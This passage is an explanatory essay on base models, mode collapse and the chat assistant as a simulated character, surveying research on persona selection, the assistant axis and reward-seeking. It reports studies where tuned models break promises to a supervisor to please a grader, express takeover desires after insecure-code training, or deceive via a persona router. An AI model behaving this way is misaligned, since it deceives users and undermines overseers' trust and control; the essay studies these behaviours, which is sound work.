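A commenter raised a more basic problem, that entropy at each token can miss the kind of collapse people notice. A model may have many ways to phrase the next sentence and still end every story at a wedding. This commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, the reverse of the result with random numbers. One of the researchers replied that they had tried using OpenAI's embeddings to compare whole completions by meaning, but had given up because the method put similar completions far apart. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) found similar repetition in ChatGPT's jokes, with the same 25 making up more than 90% of a sample of 1,008.

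Some narrowing is also deliberate. Another commenter on janus's post pointed out that if a model gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, OpenAI wants it to answer "Probably" every time, not "Yes" 80% of the time. But when the task is to pick a random number, whether a reply is good depends on the model's other replies. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect that the model also answered 97 in the last fifty conversations. This explains how RLHF could cause collapse, although text-davinci-003 seems to show little of it on this task.

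### Variety among answers that are any good

Random numbers are an unusual case because every integer in the range is an equally good answer. In most writing, a model's outputs can be more varied just because they are worse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this kind of variety by counting only differences between outputs that meet a standard of quality.

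They turned 108 programming contest problems into open-ended tasks, which specify a program's input but not its purpose, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs had the same meaning if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. The simplest form of the resulting measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled. They tested base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released for download, and models tuned from each.

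Preference tuning, the family of methods that includes RLHF, made the wording of programs less varied than in the base models, by 0.77 standard deviations, but raised their effective semantic diversity by 1.29. The programs' structure also became less varied, by 1.30 standard deviations, compared with models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers conventionally call a difference above 0.8 standard deviations large.

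The tuned models gained because more of their programs were valid. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Only 8 of the base model's programs run, and all 8 do different things, while 28 of the tuned model's programs run but do only 14 different things. The tuned model repeats itself more but still scores higher, 14/32 against 8/32. Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. They did not report the same comparison for base models.

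They also ran 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity. The base models' stories were more varied by 4.58 standard deviations when quality was ignored, but the preference-tuned models scored 1.53 standard deviations higher when it was counted. That second result depends heavily on the judge, which is itself a tuned model and may well give lower scores to the strangeness that janus was looking for.

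The number of different usable continuations in a batch is close to what matters to someone reading it, so these results challenge janus's preference, at least for short programs. They are weaker evidence about long fiction written on Loom, because Shypula and colleagues scored whole outputs that nobody had steered. Janus removed mistakes every paragraph or so, which helps most with a model that makes many of them. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment closer to janus's situation, in which Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays with a model's help. The essays were more alike when the model had been through RLHF than when it was a base model.

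All these measurements are of older models. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist finds older chat models strikingly mode-collapsed compared with newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is one experienced user's impression, but it suggests that the stereotyped replies of 2022 are a poor guide to tuned models in 2026.

### Which base models are left

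Less than six weeks after *Cyborgism* appeared, OpenAI announced, with three days' notice, that it would shut down code-davinci-002 on 23 March 2023. At least some users still had access after that date. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records that the model failed for about fifteen minutes on 2 June and then recovered, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024. In *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Microsoft promised existing customers access until 14 June 2024.

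OpenAI's recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was a tuned model. OpenAI also said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it had no plans to release new public models through its Completions interface, which continues a given piece of text. It did offer two more base models there, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to replace the original GPT-3 models. Microsoft's *Davinci-002* describes davinci-002 as smaller and faster, and mainly for fine-tuning. OpenAI scheduled both models to shut down on 28 September 2026. By November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead.

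In 2026, people can still run base models whose developers have published the weights, such as the four in the diversity study (Llama 2 with 7 or 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion). AI companies also keep base versions of much stronger models for themselves. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* quotes text from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A newer base model may have more chat habits than davinci did. Gwern argues in *mode collapse* that ChatGPT's output has spread so widely through the web and through developers who train on it that even models without RLHF pick up its collapsed style. He thinks the problem persists because tuning makes the typical answer look better, and the loss of variety is visible only when you compare many answers.

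Some users have instead prompted a chat model to write like a base model. When one of them described doing this with Claude Opus 4, using a trick of janus's, Gwern asked whether anyone had checked that the result was not just the assistant imitating one. He argued that much of a base model's value is in its rare completions, which together make up a large share of what it can write. An imitation could look right and still lack them. He suggested asking the model for random numbers or surnames, or comparing its probabilities on ordinary text with those of a real base model. Comparing probabilities would be a much better test, because text-davinci-003, a tuned model, gave fairly even random numbers in 2023.

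## The chat assistant as one simulated character among many

In janus's terms, the assistant that answers a chat user is a simulacrum, a character in a conversation transcript just as a detective is a character in a novel. The user talks to this assistant persona, not to the network.

Chat software puts the user's message into a transcript and has the model write the assistant's next turn. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as a rudimentary assistant by starting the prompt with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

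One claim is that the assistant is the same kind of thing as the other characters a base model can produce. A separate claim is that post-training only selects and refines this character, and leaves the simulator as it was. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### From *Simulators* to ChatGPT

*Simulators* says little about chat models. Scott Alexander applied its ideas to them in *Janus' Simulators* (2023). He had assumed that RLHF taught ChatGPT to stop simulating and start answering questions, until he read a remark by nostalgebraist that ChatGPT was a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Alexander concluded that GPT can only simulate, and that if trainers punish it for simulating bad characters, it simulates good ones and eventually only one character.

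His best argument is that what the assistant says about itself isn't evidence that the model has examined itself. ChatGPT will say it is a machine learning model or that it is Darth Vader, depending on which answer trainers reward. The first statement happens to be true, but the same process produces both.

That point holds even if Alexander's premise is wrong. He doesn't really defend the premise, even though janus's argument from the training objective covers only base models. He also doesn't find the conclusion entirely reassuring, because a simulated agent can still be dangerous. For example, a character trained to be helpful might try to take over the world to help more people.

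### A character with no history

A base model can infer a lot about a writer from a short text. In a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes testing whether the base version of GPT-4 could tell who wrote two forum comments. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to Gwern for his comment and about 6% to Beth Barnes for hers. Another user pointed out that Gwern was an easy case because he had posted more than 11,000 comments on the site. The chat assistant had written nothing when developers first asked a model to predict it.

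*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) starts from this idea. Developers asked a network to predict a helpful AI that did not yet exist, so the training data held no record of how it behaved. Instructions and some training in being helpful, honest and harmless ruled out certain replies but left most of the character undefined, including why it helps people and what it cares about when nobody is asking for anything.

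Telling the model that the character is a language model doesn't specify what the character is like. To predict what a language model would say as the assistant, one has to know what the assistant would say, which was the original question. nostalgebraist calls this one of the essay's main points. The details came later, as people wrote about ChatGPT and its successors and the next models were trained on that writing. Some of it was research warning that AI would deceive people and turn on them. This worried nostalgebraist because such warnings now help define the character. Several readers thought nostalgebraist was demanding that researchers stop discussing the danger, which nostalgebraist denied.

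Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but thought post-training would far outweigh this effect. He suggested imagining only two possible personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, while post-training applies far more pressure. With invented numbers, a two-bit shift toward the bad persona multiplies its odds by four, and a 20-bit shift toward the good one divides them by about a million.

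The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the two personas behave differently in training. If the bad one gives the same answers as the good one whenever someone is grading, those answers don't count against it, and the weights from pretraining remain. Some experimental evidence also supports nostalgebraist. Anthropic cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI behaving badly or well to pretraining data and found that the assistant was correspondingly worse or better after post-training.

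The gap may also be smaller now. One commenter on *the void* noted that developers now put much more effort into specifying in detail how their models should behave. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, doubted that the gap was unique to AI, since a child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves.

### Who is behind the mask

A popular drawing, which Alexander discusses, shows GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and GPT after RLHF as the same monster wearing a friendly mask. People often treat the drawing as an illustration of janus's theory. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* corrected that reading by quoting *Simulators*, where janus asked for a word for something that roleplays, one that wouldn't imply that anyone is behind the mask.

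On the masked-shoggoth view, the network has alien goals of its own, plays the assistant because doing so serves those goals, and could stop. Another possibility is that the network is like an operating system, a neutral program on which the character runs, so any goals in the output belong to the character. This is close to what janus said about base models in 2022. The operating-system view extends the idea to models after post-training and allows for small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.

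In Anthropic's February 2026 post, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, who list janus among their predecessors, rank these views by how much goal-directed behavior comes from outside any character. In the middle they place a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the router, the system deceives its user although no character is lying.

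The difference matters for safety. If the operating-system view is right, making a chat model safe means giving the assistant good intentions. Under the router view, one could understand Alice and Bob perfectly and still miss the deception. The three Anthropic researchers say they don't know which view is correct.

### Evidence for the character

Their persona selection model predicts that training a language model to produce output y in response to input x will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x.

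Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a security hole into its code half the time, and a decent one 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second example raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would comply, so the examples wouldn't help tell them apart and the probability would stay at 1%.

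Experiments have found the same pattern. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the prompts asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this effect. In an earlier experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

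These results are hard to explain if the assistant is a bundle of separately trained habits. They fit a model that represents the assistant as someone with a character and makes inferences about that character. They don't rule out something else at work, since a shoggoth choosing its next mask could make the same inferences.

The assistant's odder remarks are weaker evidence. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver items in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Probably nobody trained it to want paperclips, so the idea presumably came from those stories. But the researchers had written the opening of such a story themselves, so the result shows that the model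 can continue one, as any base model could. It is little evidence of the assistant's usual goals.

Measurements inside the network give better evidence of where the character's traits come from. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity that grew stronger in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The most influential pattern also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Bad behavior increased when the researchers strengthened this pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. So the training seems to have drawn on an existing representation of a type of person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah caution that familiar representations may be the easiest to recognize, so researchers could be overlooking any that post-training builds from scratch.

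### The assistant axis

Researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programs tried to locate the assistant among other characters. According to Anthropic's summary, they prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity for each role. They calculated the direction from the average activity for the other roles to the activity for the assistant. This "assistant axis" lined up closely with the direction along which the roles differed most. Consultants and analysts were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and hermits were at the other end.

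When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant's end of the axis, the model took on other identities more readily, sometimes inventing a human name and a career. Conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature also made models drift away from the assistant, while coding kept them near it. The researchers then tried intervening only when the activity went outside its normal range on the axis, holding it at the limit. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by about half without reducing scores on capability tests.

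The most interesting result for janus's theory is that base versions of some of these models have a very similar axis, already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This is good evidence that post-training built the assistant out of available human types. It doesn't fully answer *the void*, though. All three models date from 2024 or later, so their pretraining data probably included a lot of text by and about chatbots, and a base model from 2021 might have had no such axis. The axis also can't show whether anything is using the character for its own ends, because an actor and a sincere person could both be at the assistant's end.

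### What else post-training changes

The second claim, that post-training leaves the simulator unchanged, is harder to defend. janus never held it strictly, and wrote that a tuned model can resemble a goal-directed agent more than a simulator. *Cyborgism* says that tuning gradually makes models more goal-directed. If that is right, post-training changes both the rule that continues the text and the character the rule usually produces.

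Marks, Lindsey and Olah tested how a chat model continues text outside the assistant's turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide the assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. A pure predictor should favor neither side by much, since it is predicting what the user will say about a coin. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the pleasant outcome persisted when the researchers tried 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks and swapped the sides of the coin assigned to them. The base model behind Claude typically gave each side about 50%.

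The network may have acquired preferences of its own, it may have learned to predict stories that end as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them the simulator has changed, because it no longer gives a fair coin even odds. The change has limits. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a programming file and completed the file, much as a base model might.

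In *Jan's Shortform*, Jan objected that *the void* underestimates how much heavy reinforcement learning could change a model. Jan thought that with enough of it, the network grows new circuits. Jan had often discussed with janus the tempting idea that post-training only turns the base model's existing circuits up or down. nostalgebraist replied that published work does find internal representations of the assistant that affect its behavior, and asked which results showed otherwise. Another reader said that nobody could yet measure networks finely enough to settle the question.

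*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, approaches the question through behavior. It tests versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training, to find out whether the model was doing what its developers intended or whatever it believed its grader rewarded. The two usually produce the same behavior, which is also the difficulty with Hubinger's two personas.

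The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies on large sets of invented documents. In one set, the documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the model had no behavior to copy. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

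| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the big change came from convincing it that honesty was advantageous.

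The researchers also ran the comparison on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The model became more likely to side with the grader over the run. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead. This control is important because a model that had just become more responsive to documents in general should have shifted there too.

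A persona theorist can explain this. Human writing is full of people who work for the exam and not for the subject, and training that rewards pleasing a grader is evidence for a character of that type. But the explanation comes after the fact, and developers did not set out to create that character. A mechanism that steers towards reward from outside any character would fit the results equally well. Højmark and colleagues measured the model's behaviour on coding and honesty tasks, which doesn't show where in the network the tendency sits. A useful test would have the late version play other characters, or write the user's side of a conversation, to see whether beliefs about the grader still matter. If they affected other characters' choices as much as the assistant's, it would be hard to call the tendency a trait of the assistant.

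Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a reason to expect the persona explanation to hold up. A pretrained network already has a sophisticated ability to simulate people with goals, and training can probably adapt that ability more easily than it can build another kind of agent. They also report that the explanation did not seem to predict behavior any worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. However, they concede that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess from scratch, and that larger training runs provide more opportunity for this. The o3 results make that concession look more important, but they come from unfinished models without safety training, so they don't show how strongly a released assistant follows its grader.

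### How janus's view has moved

janus was reasoning about chat models as characters by 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose character was called Sydney, had become notorious for hostile and emotional replies. Its instructions said that Sydney could not discuss sentience or emotions and must not disagree with the user. janus asked what people had expected from this except a simulated Sydney who needs such restraints and "probably despises its chains". The instructions were meant as rules, but to a predictor they were also evidence about the kind of character who needs them.

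In a 2025 comment on *the void*, janus applied similar reasoning to training, using a scenario in which new base models tend to slip into playing Sydney and developers respond by penalizing any mention of it. janus argued that the model probably won't forget Sydney, but it may learn to pretend that it has, and the habit of pretending may spread. Later models could then pick up the idea that all language models are secretly like Sydney and have learned to hide it. janus would prefer post-training to teach a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and understand how it differs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah similarly advise training a model to say that it can't reveal its confidential instructions rather than to deny knowing them, since a false denial suggests a character who is willing to lie.

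janus presented the Sydney story as something to imagine and reported no experiment. But the comment does show how far the emphasis has shifted. In 2022 janus described characters that vanish when the scene changes and a rule that is indifferent to them. By 2025 janus was writing about models with a self-image, shaped by the models before them, and about developers who need to pay attention to "model psychology". This isn't a retraction, because the 2022 account was about base models and the later one is about what training makes of them. janus also disagreed with the idea that writing about misalignment is dangerous in itself. If a model stays safe only as long as it never reads about misalignment, janus argued, the method that made it safe is likely to fail anyway, and it may be better to find that out early.
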